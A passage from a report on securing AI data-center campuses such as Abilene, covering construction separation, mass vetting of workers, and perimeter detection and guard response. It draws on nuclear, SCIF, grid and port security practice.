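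NRC's staff reviewed the plan for Vogtle before that work began, and *Introduction and Interfaces*, a chapter of the safety evaluation, describes their review. Vogtle shared part of its application with a planned plant called Bellefonte, whose owner had written that the controls were not required unless a reactor was operating on the site. The staff asked Vogtle's applicant to commit to having the controls in place whenever a reactor was operating there, and the applicant did. The staff also noted that rainwater runoff from a construction site could disturb the reactor next door. Units 3 and 4 stand at least 800 feet apart, measured between their centers, but mainly to leave room for a heavy-lift crane, so the plan relied more on procedures than on distance.

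Much of this would transfer to an AI campus. A table of hazards, limits on the schedule and regular reviews cost little compared with a building worth billions. The size of the workforce is no obstacle either, since more than 14,000 people worked on Vogtle's first two reactors at the peak. The written agreement would matter even more at Abilene, where Lancium, Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI would all have to agree on who can stop a job that endangers a building in operation. Vogtle did not need one because Southern Nuclear, the applicant for the new reactors, already operated the old ones.

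NRC can refuse a license to a nuclear plant, but no regulator has comparable control over the security of a private data center in Texas. Engineers using this method can also list hazards such as a crane falling on a transformer, but they can't list everything a spy with a valid badge might do. And because NRC judged Vogtle's plan in advance, its review is evidence of careful planning but not of how well the controls worked.

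### What secure government rooms add

The SL5 draft standard borrows construction rules from those for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), which are shielded government rooms. The current SCIF construction rules are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021). According to the property company Cushman & Wakefield, that edition still applies after a government memo of May 2026.

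Before the construction contract for a SCIF is awarded, a site security manager writes a construction security plan and an accrediting official has to approve it. The manager then inspects the site until the work is complete and has three business days to report any departure from the plan. Site controls can include identity checks, vehicle inspections and random searches at the entrances and exits. If the accrediting official asks, surveillance technicians also watch the builders. These technicians are American citizens with Top Secret clearances, as the Society of American Military Engineers (SAME) explains in *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire*.

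A renovation is the closest match to a campus, because part of the facility is already in use. The builder must put up barriers that keep workers away from the people using the rooms and prevent the workers from seeing in. On a campus, a chain-link fence would keep workers out but would not block their view.

A new SCIF must also be accredited before the user takes over the building or at the same moment, according to NAVFAC Washington's *SCIF and SAPF Construction* (2022), a presentation from the Navy's construction command. A campus that followed this rule would keep model weights out of a building until an independent inspector had accepted it. Racks could still arrive earlier to save time, as long as they held nothing secret.

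SAME's *Concept to Clearance* (2026) recommends that designers put every security detail into the drawings so that builders don't have to interpret the standard themselves. This suits a campus of eight similar buildings, since one correct drawing can serve all of them. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that manufacturers sometimes advertise prefabricated units as ready for accreditation, and that the claim may not be accurate.

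A commercial campus could adopt the approved plan, the single responsible manager, the solid barriers and the inspection before use, but it could not closely watch every builder across a whole site. w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* reports that Crusoe thanked 7,000 tradespeople who came to the site every day, and no operator is likely to find enough cleared technicians to watch that many. It might find enough for one hardened building. The operator could also finish the work around that building first, so that few builders have reason to go near it once the weights arrive. Checks on the workers would still matter, because people can get through the gates in even a good barrier.

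### What outsiders can check

Crusoe's September 2025 announcement focuses on speed, cooling and chips. Oracle reported the same month that the campus was running while construction continued. Neither company explained how it separated the operating part of the campus from the construction.

The most candid public account comes from the industry panel at which Lemke spoke, moderated by Hannah Behnke, Microsoft's senior director of data center physical security. According to Locksmith Ledger, the panel described sites where half the campus may be live while thousands of contractors work next door on the next phase. Lemke said some sites have 5,000 to 7,000 workers and compared them to small cities. He also called workplace safety a very big risk, and a security barrier must not trap people in an emergency. The panelists all worked for companies that sell equipment or services to data centers,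 so they know these sites well but also benefit from concern about them. The article gives no figures for how often badges stay active too long or builders enter the wrong building.

Satellite images help establish dates but show little else. Epoch AI judged that Building 1 was complete partly because cars were parked in neat rows beside it, but satellite images cannot show who holds a working access badge.

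An operator's silence about security is weak evidence of how well a site is protected, because it has good reasons not to publish its fence lines and guard routes. In the Vogtle nuclear plant's application, the NRC withheld the security plan but published its review of the construction hazards, so outsiders can see that competent reviewers asked questions and got answers. An independent auditor could offer the same compromise for an AI campus.

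The best way to find out whether separation works would be to count its failures. Operators should be able to use existing badge records to count how many builders could still open a live building a week after finishing work there, and outage logs to count how many interruptions began with a construction mistake. At Abilene, they could also compare the same buildings before and after about November 2026, when construction among them ends, leaving only Microsoft's site next door. The barriers probably worked if unauthorized entries and construction-related outages were already rare during the overlap, but not if they were frequent and then fell sharply.

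Clean records cannot rule out a skilled spy, who would try not to appear in them. As a further check, an operator could hire people to try to get from the construction side into a live data hall after each handover. An auditor could then publish how often they succeeded without revealing how. Auditors could also search a sample of finished buildings for leftover networks and unexplained equipment.

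It would also help to know what was running in the live buildings. If OpenAI kept its most valuable weights elsewhere until the builders had left, the 13 months at Abilene mainly put hardware and uptime at risk. Training its best models there from the first autumn would also have risked theft of the weights, and OpenAI would have needed much stronger proof that the barriers held.

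## Vetting thousands of construction and operations workers

Barriers between live and unfinished buildings keep out only people without the right badge, and vetting determines who gets one. Vetting means checking a person's identity, record and loyalties before and during their access. A company with a few hundred employees can do this slowly and thoroughly, but a gigawatt campus takes in thousands of people who work for many firms and may leave after one phase of the job. Specialists disagree about how closely employers should check these workers and whether employers can do it well without the government's help.

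### How worried the industry is

In a 2026 survey by the trade association AFCOM, 61% of respondents listed human threats among their top concerns, and 58% listed ransomware. Human threats led the list for the first time in ten years, according to *The New Front Line* (Kleyman, 2026). In the same survey, 84% had changed their physical security requirements over the past one to two years, and stricter vetting of vendors and contractors was among the most common changes.

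The 61% figure only loosely measures concern about insiders, because "human threats" also includes outsiders such as protesters. The American Security Project cites the same number as a figure for physical security, which is different again. AFCOM describes its *State of the Data Center 2026 Executive Summary* as based on a survey of data center professionals, without giving a sample size. According to Business Wire, respondents to the 2025 edition named their top five concerns, so a threat could score highly without being anyone's main concern.

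The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's mandatory security standards, rated insider risk for its *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap*, published in January 2026. Its staff listed 34 risks, surveyed the industry, dropped the less pressing ones and scored the remaining 22 on five-point scales. Insiders scored 3.75 for likelihood and 4.67 for impact, ranking fourth overall behind supply chain compromise, physical attacks and phishing.

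That impact score tied with two others for the highest in the assessment, but seven risks scored higher on likelihood. The American Security Project mistakenly calls both scores the highest. NERC advises reading the scores as high, medium or low because they rest largely on professional judgment. The scores also cover only harm to grid reliability, so they apply better to a campus's power plant than to the theft of model weights.

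### What each check can find

| Check | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | False names, borrowed Social Security numbers | A spy who uses a real name |
| Work authorization | People with no legal right to work in the country | Convincing forgeries, and anything about intent |
| Criminal record | Convictions for theft, fraud or violence | Crimes nobody prosecuted, and many foreign records |
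| Credit history | Heavy debts, signs of financial fraud | Private loans, bribes in cash |
| Foreign ties | Contacts or interests that a state could exploit, matches on watchlists | Ties the person hides, and recruits who have none |
| Continuing review | New arrests, new debts, changes in behavior | A recruit who behaves normally |

The hardest person to catch is a recruit with a clean record. A hostile intelligence service can choose whom it approaches, and it has good reason to choose someone who will pass vetting. It can also wait until an employer has finished checking a worker and then offer money or make threats, so initial checks cannot detect this kind of recruitment.

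Many insiders who cause security incidents mean no harm. NERC's *2025 Emerging Security Risks Survey Supplemental Information* (2025) defines insider threats to include careless people, such as someone who lets a stranger follow them through a secure door, and people who make mistakes. *Malicious Insider Threat*, from MRO, the body that oversees grid reliability in the Midwest, attributes 65% of insider incidents across all industries in 2024 to unintentional mistakes and 31% to malicious acts. Background checks do little to prevent unintentional incidents, and training and doors that admit one person at a time probably do more.

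### Three industries that must check their workers

No federal rule specifically requires background checks for access to AI data centers, the American Security Project noted in June 2026. The main exception is commercial cloud sites that host federal systems, which must follow the physical security rules of FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services. Nuclear plants, grid operators and ports must check their workers, though their rules differ widely.

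| | Nuclear plants (10 CFR 73.56) | Grid operators (CIP-004) | Ports (TWIC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs clearance | People with unescorted access to protected areas, or who could affect safety through a computer | Staff and contractors with access to the grid's more important control systems | Workers who need access to secure areas of ports and ships |
| Main checks | Identity, work history, credit, references, criminal record, psychological test | Identity, seven years of criminal history | Criminal record, immigration status, watchlists |
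| Who decides | The plant's owner | The grid company | The federal government |
| Repeat checks | Every five years, or three for sensitive jobs | Every seven years | At renewal, every five years |
| Time taken | No fixed limit | No fixed limit | More than 45 days in some cases |

The nuclear rule is the strictest. *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, as it stood in July 2026 in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, requires the plant owner to contact every employer a worker had in the past year and the main employer for each month of the two years before that. If a former employer doesn't answer within three business days, the owner must record this and find another source. A companion rule in the eCFR requires the owner to send fingerprints to the FBI. Workers who have been given access must report arrests and watch their colleagues for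 worrying behavior. They learn to spot it in a course that ends with an exam.

Nuclear plant owners don't need an access authorization program during early construction. They must have one in place before nuclear fuel enters the protected area. eCFR's *Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants*, a rule for newer reactor designs, similarly sets the deadline at the first loading of fuel. An AI campus could start its strictest checks when model weights arrive. This would exempt workers who clear land and pour foundations, but not those who install locks and network cables that will stay in the finished building.

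The nuclear industry also avoids repeating vetting. A person who leaves one plant on good terms and applies to another within 30 days needs only to give consent, disclose their history and prove their identity. Plant owners also share refusals, and a person refused by one plant can't enter another, even with an escort, until they pass the full process. A contractor may carry out parts of the investigation, but only the owner can grant access. The owner's contracts must allow surprise audits of contractors and their subcontractors.

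Grid companies do less vetting. NERC's *CIP-004-7* covers control systems of medium and high importance, but NERC's roadmap found that most of the grid's operational technology now falls outside those categories. To be allowed in, workers must have had a risk assessment within the last seven years, according to the rule quoted in NERC's *CIP-004-8 Technical Rationale* (2023). When someone's job ends, the company must cancel their access within 24 hours, according to The Art of Service's *NERC CIP NERCCIP-2*, a summary for compliance staff.

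The grid's criminal background check has a gap that would matter on a construction site. As reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CIP-004-7 3.2.2*, the rule covers only a person's current home and places where they have lived for at least six months in a row. An electrician who moves to a new project every four months could pass without anyone searching court records in most of the places where he has worked. *Security Self-Assessments*, from ReliabilityFirst, another regional grid body, adds that no enforceable NERC standard covers insider threat management as a whole.

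Ports most resemble a campus under construction, with many employers and a shifting workforce. Port workers need a Transportation Worker Identification Credential (TWIC) from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). TSA vets the applicants, and employers at different ports can rely on the same card. TSA can use Interpol information, terrorist watchlists and other government databases, according to Georgia Department of Driver Services' *TWIC, HME and TSA Pre✓ Application Program*. Some convictions disqualify an applicant only until seven years after conviction and five years after release, and applicants can seek waivers for some permanent bars, as the National Security Law Firm explains.

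A portable card of this kind would suit builders better than the full nuclear program because an electrician could move from Abilene to the campus in Shackelford County without a new investigation. The main drawback is the wait. TSA's *TWIC* advises people to apply at least 60 days before they need the card, but a contractor may want a crew within a week.

### What the law lets an employer do

A company that wants to copy these programs voluntarily faces several federal limits. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer needs a worker's written permission to buy a background report and must show the worker the report before refusing a job because of it. For jobs that pay less than $75,000 a year, the report generally can't include arrests more than seven years old, although it can include older convictions. Bloomberg News reports that the permanent jobs guaranteed at Abilene must pay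 an average of $57,600, so this limit probably covers many of them.

A blanket ban on hiring people with convictions can violate Title VII of the Civil Rights Act if it excludes one racial group more than others and the employer can't show that the job requires it. Under disability law, employers can give a psychological test that counts as a medical examination only after making a job offer. Another law bars most private employers from using lie detectors.

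Foreign ties are the most difficult subject to vet. Immigration law generally forbids employers to prefer citizens over refugees and many permanent residents, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship. Title VII also prohibits discrimination based on national origin. The government can require that American citizens watch the workers who build its secure rooms, but a private campus can't turn away everyone born in China. It can ask all applicants the same questions about conflicts of interest, but a spy won't answer them honestly.

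These limits make a strong case for government help. Commercial background reports draw on court records and credit bureaus, but most private employers can't search the FBI's fingerprint files or the government's watchlists unless a law allows it. Congress gave nuclear plants a legal way to do so and could do the same for AI campuses. It would also have to give workers a way to challenge mistakes. The nuclear rule entitles people who are refused access to know the reason and to get an independent review. Port workers generally have 60 days to respond to an initial refusal. For construction workers, the job may be over by the time they win a three-month appeal.

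### What happens with 18,000 people

If a campus has 9,000 workers, as Abilene did at its peak, and the whole workforce turns over once in a year, employers have to check 18,000 people, or 72 a day over 250 working days. If each check took 45 days, about 2,200 people would be waiting at any time, equal to roughly a quarter of the workforce.

Suppose a hostile service has recruited one worker in 10,000, although nobody outside such a service knows the real rate. Among 18,000 people, the expected number of recruits is 1.8, and the chance of at least one is about 83%. If the rate were ten times lower, that chance would still be 16%. A criminal record check would probably clear any recruits, because the service would have avoided anyone with a record.

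A deeper check would produce many false alarms. Suppose an adversary had recruited two of about 18,000 workers. Even an impressive check, one that flagged half of all recruits and only 5% of honest workers, would flag about one recruit and 900 honest people. The other recruit would pass and receive a badge.

Basic checks are still worth doing. They stop people with false identities or recent convictions for theft, who are surely more common on a building site than spies. They also force a hostile intelligence service to find someone with a clean record and a useful trade. But deeply investigating all 18,000 people would be a poor use of investigators' time, since they would spend nearly all of it on people who pose no threat.

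### Sorting jobs by access

An operator can greatly reduce the vetting problem if it groups jobs by what each worker can reach. The split below is also invented, but most construction work plausibly happens away from running servers.

| Type of job | Jobs | People to check in a year | Per working day | Possible controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work outside live buildings | 8,000 | 16,000 | 64 | Identity, work authorization, basic criminal check |
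| Occasional work inside them | 900 | 1,800 | 7 | The same checks, plus an escort |
| Regular access to data halls or control rooms | 100 | 200 | Fewer than 1 | Full investigation, continuing review, two-person rule |

Fewer than one full investigation a day is manageable, even if each takes weeks. A hostile service would aim for the jobs with the most access, so the chance of finding a recruit among those 200 people would be higher than the 2% expected if recruits were spread evenly. The money saved on the other 17,800 people should go toward checking this group properly.

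Workers should be sorted by what their work could affect later, rather than by where they work today. Someone who installs door locks, cameras or control equipment in an empty building can affect it long after the servers arrive, so those jobs should be grouped with the more sensitive ones from the start. A bricklayer's job in the same building may not need to be.

Escorts let people without full clearance do short jobs in sensitive areas while someone with clearance watches. If 150 such workers entered live buildings in a day and each escort could watch five, the operator would need 30 escorts. Each escort would have to know enough about the work to notice an electrician opening the wrong cabinet. Escorts also provide no protection if they are bored and looking at their phones, and Kleyman considers enforcing escort rules as important as cameras and gates.

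Under a two-person rule, nobody may do certain tasks alone, such as opening a server rack or changing the software that controls a turbine. If one worker in 10,000 were a recruit and pairs were random, only about one pair in 100 million would consist of two recruits. Real pairs are less reliable, because the same foreman may have hired both people or the second may sign off without looking. Choosing the second person from a different company and changing the pairs often would help with the first problem, but only supervision helps with the second.

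These controls have a large advantage over vetting because they work without anyone knowing who the recruit is. MRO notes that technical warning signs, such as suspicious entries in computer logs, usually appear after an insider has begun an attack. An escort or a second technician may be able to stop the attack early, at the rack.

### Who is actually on site

Sorting jobs is useless if the operator doesn't know who is doing them. The best public account of the Abilene workforce is a TIME investigation into worker safety, *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs* (Chow, 2026). It draws on federal safety filings, two lawsuits, emergency call logs and interviews with three workers.

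The filings record three workers breaking their legs in 2025. An excavator pinned one, 1,400 pounds of glass panels fell on another, and a third fell from a ladder. The sheriff's log lists 14 emergency calls from the first Stargate site since December 2024. Two electricians, who had signed nondisclosure agreements and spoke anonymously, described poor hygiene and pressure to keep working in extreme heat. A worker was found dead on the site in October 2025. Police suspected a medical event, but their investigation was still open the following May.

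Oracle replied the same day. Souders wrote that a review by Oracle and its partners did not support the article's central claims, and cited more than 14,000 safety inspections and the low injury rate Oracle had given TIME. Oracle declined to give TIME the data behind that rate, and employers keep the injury logs themselves, so outsiders can't settle the dispute from published figures.

The article's description of the subcontractor chain is its more useful part for vetting. DPR Construction is a lead contractor, and the safety filings also name a local glass company and a construction supplier. Delivery drivers filed both lawsuits, and one of them was hurt at a second Stargate site in the city. A driver may enter a site, work among the crews for an hour and leave without joining the workforce of any company there. MRO warns that contracted services at power companies may escape controls that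 apply to direct employees, and each extra layer of subcontracting makes that easier.

One electrician alleged that undocumented workers were on the site and were too frightened to complain. Crusoe told TIME that it follows employment law and hires only people authorized to work in the United States, but this covers only its own hiring. Souders wrote that construction employers on the site must verify eligibility, which each employer does for itself. Neither mentioned an audit of the subcontractors' checks. A single anonymous allegation is weak evidence that any subcontractor failed to verify eligibility, but an audit would be a far better way to find out than relying on a denial.

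Immigration status is a poor predictor of whether someone is a spy. It matters in vetting because someone working under another person's name has avoided every check on their own record, and because someone who fears deportation is easier to blackmail. Treating workers honestly would reduce the risk of blackmail more than another database search would.

The published totals don't show how many different people have worked at the site. Oracle told TIME that some 8,000 people had worked 20 million hours, while Souders gave up to 9,000 workers and nearly 20 million hours. At 60 hours a week, that is around 6,700 years of work, over about two years of construction. Either a fairly stable crew or a much larger number of people who each stayed a few months could have done it, and the second would have required more vetting.

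The working conditions alleged in the article would weaken any system that relies on colleagues to report suspicious behavior. People who think they will lose their jobs for complaining about drinking water are unlikely to tell a manager that a coworker has been photographing server racks. The article does not cover background checks, intruders or stolen equipment, and a site with a bad safety record can still have excellent badge control.

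### Permanent staff and guards

The permanent workforce is much easier to vet. Bloomberg News reported in January 2025 that Crusoe expected more than 100 full-time jobs, including data center technicians, turbine plant operators and maintenance workers. Oracle later forecast nearly 1,700 permanent jobs for the campus and its expansion, which is still under a tenth of the 18,000 people in the example above. Repeat checks every three or five years make sense for permanent workers because they stay for years, while a builder who leaves after eight months would be gone before the first one.

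They also have far more opportunity to do harm. A technician learns which alarms staff ignore and who covers the night shift, and may handle equipment worth many times a lifetime's salary. If the average wage is close to the $57,600 minimum, a state could easily afford a bribe of several years' pay. Higher pay for the most sensitive jobs and confidential help for staff who fall into debt might therefore reduce this risk as much as a deeper background investigation would.

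Guards need separate treatment because they control everyone else's access and often work for an outside company. The nuclear rule's strictest group includes armed officers, alarm station operators, the people who search for weapons, and the managers who grant access. They all need new criminal and credit checks every three years and a new psychological assessment every five. Texas licenses private guards and uses their fingerprints to check for a criminal record, which is more than it does for an ordinary builder, but a license is weak evidence of whether a guard would take a bribe to leave a door open.

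Souders's reply doesn't mention guards or background checks, so it doesn't show how Abilene handles either. A sensible operator would at least keep the guard company from both vetting its own staff and issuing their badges. The nuclear rule goes further and requires checks on the people who do the vetting.

### What would settle the dispute

A head count would provide the cheapest useful evidence. An operator could compare badge records with every subcontractor's payroll and with the people who actually pass through the gates in a week. If the three lists nearly match, the chain of subcontractors is under control and the operator can move on to deeper checks. If hundreds of names are missing from one list, it would be a mistake to spend money on better investigations of the remaining names.

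To learn whether government help is worth the delay, TSA or the FBI could run a trial on several thousand workers who had already passed a commercial check. The trial should count how many people the government's databases flag, how many of those flags are upheld on appeal, and how long each decision takes. A handful of serious cases among workers bound for data halls would justify a law giving operators access to these databases. If nearly all the flags turned out to be old convictions or mistaken identities, employers could reasonably keep relying on commercial checks.

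Neither exercise would measure protection against a recruit with a clean record. To measure that, an operator could choose people with clean records as the testers it hires to try its barriers after each handover, and start them in ordinary construction jobs without telling the guards. Because these testers would pass the background check, the exercise would test whether escorts, door controls and coworkers stop them before they reach a rack. A site that stops them repeatedly has less need to investigate thousands of builders in depth.

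## Watching and defending a perimeter several kilometers long

The perimeter of a square 1,000-acre campus is about 8 km long. It has to deal with people who have no reason to enter and so aren't covered by vetting and badges. A determined adult can get over or through most fences quickly, so a fence is useful mainly for detecting intruders early. How useful that warning is depends on how quickly guards can arrive.

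### Detect, delay, respond

The usual way to design physical protection comes from nuclear security. *Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013), a presentation from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, divides the work into three functions. Sensors and staff detect an intruder, barriers and distance delay him, and guards respond. Once the first alarm sounds, guards can stop him only if they arrive before he finishes what he came to do.

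Suppose an intruder takes 30 seconds to climb the fence, five minutes to cross the site, one minute to force a door and one minute to wreck the equipment behind it. The guards need four minutes to check an alarm and reach the building.

- If a sensor raises the alarm as he comes off the fence, he still needs seven minutes, and the guards arrive with three to spare.
- If the first alarm comes when he starts on the door, he needs only two minutes, and the guards arrive two minutes late.
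- If the owner fits a door that takes five minutes to force, the door alarm leaves six minutes and the guards win again.
- If the owner instead builds a fence that takes five more minutes to climb but puts no sensor on it, the guards still arrive two minutes late.

Delay before detection therefore gives the guards no extra time. Aragon defines the critical detection point as the last point on an intruder's route where an alarm still leaves the guards enough time to respond. With the original door, that point is the fence. Guards have more time to stop a thief, who must also carry away what he stole, than a saboteur, who is finished once the damage is done.

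Detecting an intruder takes both a sensor that raises an alarm and a person who recognizes that the alarm is real. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) multiplies the probabilities of these two steps. If a sensor notices 90% of intruders and an operator correctly judges 80% of its alarms, the detection rate is 72%.

Adding layers helps, within limits. *Defense in Depth* (2019), a mathematical treatment of layered defenses, assumes that defenders detect an intruder at a constant rate while he is at a layer. His chance of passing every layer undetected is then e^(−nλτ), where n is the number of layers, λ the detection rate and τ the time he spends at each layer. With three layers, two minutes at each and a detection rate of 0.2 per minute, his chance is 30%. Doubling any one of these numbers cuts it to 9%. Because the three are multiplied, the paper recommends increasing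 them together. The formula also assumes that the layers fail independently, but thick fog or a power cut could stop several from working at once.

Designers disagree about how much to rely on deterrence. Britain's approach to forcible attacks starts with it, according to NPSA's *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* (2023). Training slides from Oak Ridge National Laboratory recommend designing to defeat the intruder instead, because deterrence is hard to measure and doesn't work on everyone. A visible camera probably deters some copper thieves, but an owner can't count how many.

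The whole method assumes someone who arrives over the ground. A fence does nothing against a missile, and drones raise problems of their own.

### How distance changes the sum

The table compares two square sites, with guards who run from the center at 3 meters per second. The fixed posts are about 500 meters apart along the fence.

| | 50 acres | 1,000 acres |
|---|---|---|
| Length of fence | 1.8 km | 8 km |
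| Center to nearest fence | 225 m | About 1 km |
| Time to run there | 75 seconds | 5 minutes 35 seconds |
| Time to run to a corner | 1 minute 46 seconds | 7 minutes 54 seconds |
| Fixed posts | 4 | 16 |
| Guards to staff them all the time | 17 | 67 |

The larger site has 20 times the area but only about 4.5 times the fence length. The distance is the problem, because a guard who could reach any side of the small site in 75 seconds needs over five minutes on the large one.

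Distance also slows the intruder. If the target is a central building and guards are already there, an alarm at the fence gives them several minutes to prepare, which they would not have on a small site. The distance puts guards at a disadvantage when the target is near the edge, as a substation or storage yard often is, or when nothing detects the intruder until he reaches the building. A large site can therefore be easier to defend than a small one if it has good sensors at the fence, but it is harder to defend without them.

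Real sites are rarely square. A 1,000-acre rectangle four times as long as it is wide has a 10 km fence, and its far ends are 2 km from the center. Guards also drive, and a vehicle averaging 10 meters per second covers a kilometer in 100 seconds if there is a clear road. On a campus under construction, trenches, stacked materials and concrete trucks can block a route that was open the day before.

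Guards are expensive because each post must be staffed around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so one post needs 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks. If leave, sickness and training take six weeks of each person's year, the figure rises to about 4.7, and the 16 posts need 76 guards instead of 67. These guards would cover only the fence, and the gates and control room would need additional staff.

Mobile patrols are a better use of the money than fixed posts, but only if sensors show the guards where to go. An operator could divide the 1,000 acres into four equal squares and keep two guards with a vehicle in the middle of each. Covering all shifts takes 34 people, before allowing for leave. Each pair is about 500 meters from the nearest outer fence, less than three minutes away even on foot.

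Most people cross the perimeter at a gate. If a guard spends ten seconds on each badge, checking the 9,000 workers who came to Abilene at the peak takes 25 guard-hours, so getting them all in within an hour takes 25 lanes. A site manager who has fewer lanes and a concrete pour running late will be tempted to let workers in unchecked. The IAEA asks for balanced protection, meaning that an intruder should meet comparable resistance on any route. By that standard, money spent on the fence is wasted if the gates can't check everyone during the morning rush.

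### Sensors and false alarms

A line of sensors can replace most of the guards who would otherwise watch the fence. Sandia's first perimeter with built-in detection and assessment dates from 1949 (Sandia National Laboratories, 2024), and designers have since added many kinds of sensor.

| Sensor | How it works | What it can miss | Common false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence vibration | Feels someone climbing or cutting | Anyone who gets in without disturbing the fence | Wind, hail, passing traffic, machinery |
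| Ground radar | Tracks moving objects by reflected radio waves | People behind buildings, earth piles or dips in the ground | Wildlife, moving vegetation |
| Thermal camera | Shows differences in heat | A person about as warm as the background | Animals, hot equipment |
| Lidar | Times reflected laser light to measure distance | Anything out of its line of sight | Animals, blowing debris |
| Video analysis | Software picks out people and vehicles in camera images | Whatever darkness or fog hides, and people it misclassifies | Staff and builders doing their jobs |

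IAEA guidance supports most of these entries. The ones for thermal cameras and lidar partly extrapolate from its remarks on simpler infrared sensors, which work best when a person is much warmer or cooler than the surroundings. Such sensors may work less well on a Texas summer evening, when the ground may be close to body temperature.

Designers combine sensor types because each has different blind spots. Security Today's *Modern AI Campuses Need Layered Perimeter Security Systems* describes a common arrangement for sites larger than 50 acres. Radar detects movement, a thermal camera confirms it at night, and a visible-light camera turns toward it so an operator can see who it is. Radar can also distinguish a person walking along the fence from one heading for a substation. According to the article, just adding more ordinary cameras floods the control room with alerts.

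The number of those alerts grows with the length of the fence. If each 100 meters produces one false alarm a day, the 50-acre site has 18 a day and the 1,000-acre site has 80. One operator can handle either number at two minutes per alarm. But if construction raises the rate tenfold, which seems plausible when trucks shake the fence and crews work beside it, the large site would have 800 alarms a day, and checking them would take almost 27 hours. If a real intruder came once a month, his alarm would be one among 24,000, and an operator who had dismissed the previous thousand would probably dismiss it too.

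IAEA describes three ways to reduce the number, and each has a cost on a construction site:

- **Remove the cause.** A clear strip along the fence keeps out plants, animals and vehicles, but builders want that land for parking and storage.
- **Turn the sensor down.** It then ignores the wind and possibly a careful intruder as well.
- **Filter the alarms.** Two different sensors can share one alarm that sounds only when both notice something. This removes many false alarms, but the pair catches fewer intruders than either sensor would alone.

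Operators can also switch off the alarms in an area while authorized people work there. On a campus where crews work long shifts for two years, that could leave part of the perimeter without alarms for much of that time. It would be safer to keep the sensors on and station a guard wherever crews are working.

Vendors say software has largely solved the problem, but the sources cited here don't give the test results needed to confirm it. *Why Physical Security Is Critical to the Future of Data Centers* (Lemke, 2026) repeats an industry report's claim that properly trained AI analysis can cut false alarms by up to 90%, which would bring the 800 alarms back to 80. Lemke's company, Pavion, installs these systems, and he gives neither the test conditions nor the share of real intruders the software ignored. That share matters because software can reduce false alarms by discarding more alarms of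 every kind, including real ones. Security Today also gives no test results for its combination of sensors.

Public laboratories, which have less commercial interest in the results, are working on the same problem. Idaho National Laboratory's *Advanced Security Sensors and Delay* describes research for nuclear plants on merging radar and thermal images and detecting deliberate movement. Even good laboratory results would not transfer directly to Abilene. According to the IAEA, nobody can assign a fixed detection rate to a sensor, despite some manufacturers' claims, because the rate changes with the ground, the weather, the settings and the age of the equipment. The agency recommends trying several sensors on a test strip at the site through all seasons before buying a full system.

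A builder who goes from bare land to a working building in 16 months barely has time for such tests, and the test strip may be a road by the following spring. Lemke says late planning commonly leaves perimeter protection incomplete when a site starts operating. A reasonable compromise is to start the test strip when land clearing starts, use temporary towers with radar and cameras in the meantime, and repeat the tests whenever the fence moves.

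### What intruders have done so far

Most recorded incidents in the United States involve copper and other goods that can be resold. Shortly before 12:30 a.m. on July 31, 2026, police answered a burglary report at a data center construction site in Sterling, Virginia. They stopped a rental truck, found about $100,000 worth of copper wire and arrested three men, according to Baxtel. A month earlier, investigators near Chicago had recovered $1.3 million in stolen goods from two trailers. About $1 million of that was data center equipment reported stolen in Florida, and the rest was copper wire from Alabama (Fortune, 2026). A campus has to protect deliveries in transit as well as on site.

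In the most serious case, prosecutors allege that a 23-year-old man entered a fenced substation in Mesa, Arizona, in the early hours of June 21, 2026, and placed a homemade bomb on a breaker. The substation supplies a nearby data center. Focal News' *Mesa Man Indicted in SRP Substation Bombing That Caused $148K in Damage* (2026) reports that the explosion burned him severely and that he called 911 himself. Weiss (2026), in *Suspect electrocuted while tampering with Mesa utility substation, police say*, reported that day that officers had found him during a welfare check. A grand jury has indicted him, and his trial is tentatively set for March 2027.

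If the allegations are true, the fence did not stop him and the police arrived after the damage was done. Focal News mentions no alarm from the substation, though the utility may have had one. It also gives no motive and no sign that the data center lost power, so the case is weak evidence of a campaign against AI. The case does show that one person can reach the breakers at a site like this.

Protest is far more common and much less dangerous. By early August 2026, police had arrested at least 37 people that year for protesting against data centers, most of whom had behaved peacefully, according to Morales (2026), *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far for protesting*. Intelligence bulletins obtained by Wired discuss possible attacks on data centers and power systems, and one from Virginia warns of extremists scouting technology sites, according to Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech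 extremism' amid AI backlash*. These warnings justify watching the fence, but they don't show how often anyone has tried to cross it. Operators rarely report intrusions, so the public cases are surely only some of the total.

### What lies outside the fence

A campus depends on equipment outside its perimeter, where its own guards can't see it. Power lines may run many kilometers to the site. A gas plant needs a pipeline, some cooling systems need a steady supply of water, and the servers need fiber-optic cables to connect to their users.

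The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* warns that stronger protection at the main site may push attackers toward these supplies, or toward contractors and access roads. The argument draws on an analysis in the journal *CTC Sentinel* that describes its own framework as theoretical and doesn't predict how often such attacks will occur. The argument is still plausible, because a substation can be much easier to enter than a data hall and its loss could stop every server it powers.

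Thieves already cause this kind of damage without meaning to disrupt anyone's computing. Baxtel reports that AT&T counted more than 10,000 copper thefts in 2025, with losses of about $82 million, or roughly $8,000 per theft. WNYC's *Thieves are targeting the world's copper. This phone company is fighting back* describes thieves cutting cable from telephone poles. Thieves working in the dark may also cut fiber, mistaking it for copper.

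Bloomberg Government reports that some operators now build their own substations. When substations are on the campus, as at Abilene, the site's guards can protect the transformers, but the incoming lines remain exposed. A cheaper protection is a second supply that takes a different route. IAEA makes the general point that spare equipment helps against sabotage only if it is kept apart from the original. A second fiber cable in the same trench helps if the first one fails, but an attacker can cut both in one place. NPSA recommends locking and monitoring the covers over cable chambers, which owners often overlook.

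For a campus that runs on on-site gas power, the gas pipeline matters more than the transmission line. The Shackelford County campus will run on its own engines, so an attack on the grid would not stop it, but losing its gas supply could. A campus with both grid power and turbines can survive the loss of either if each can carry the critical load alone.

### Waiting for the police

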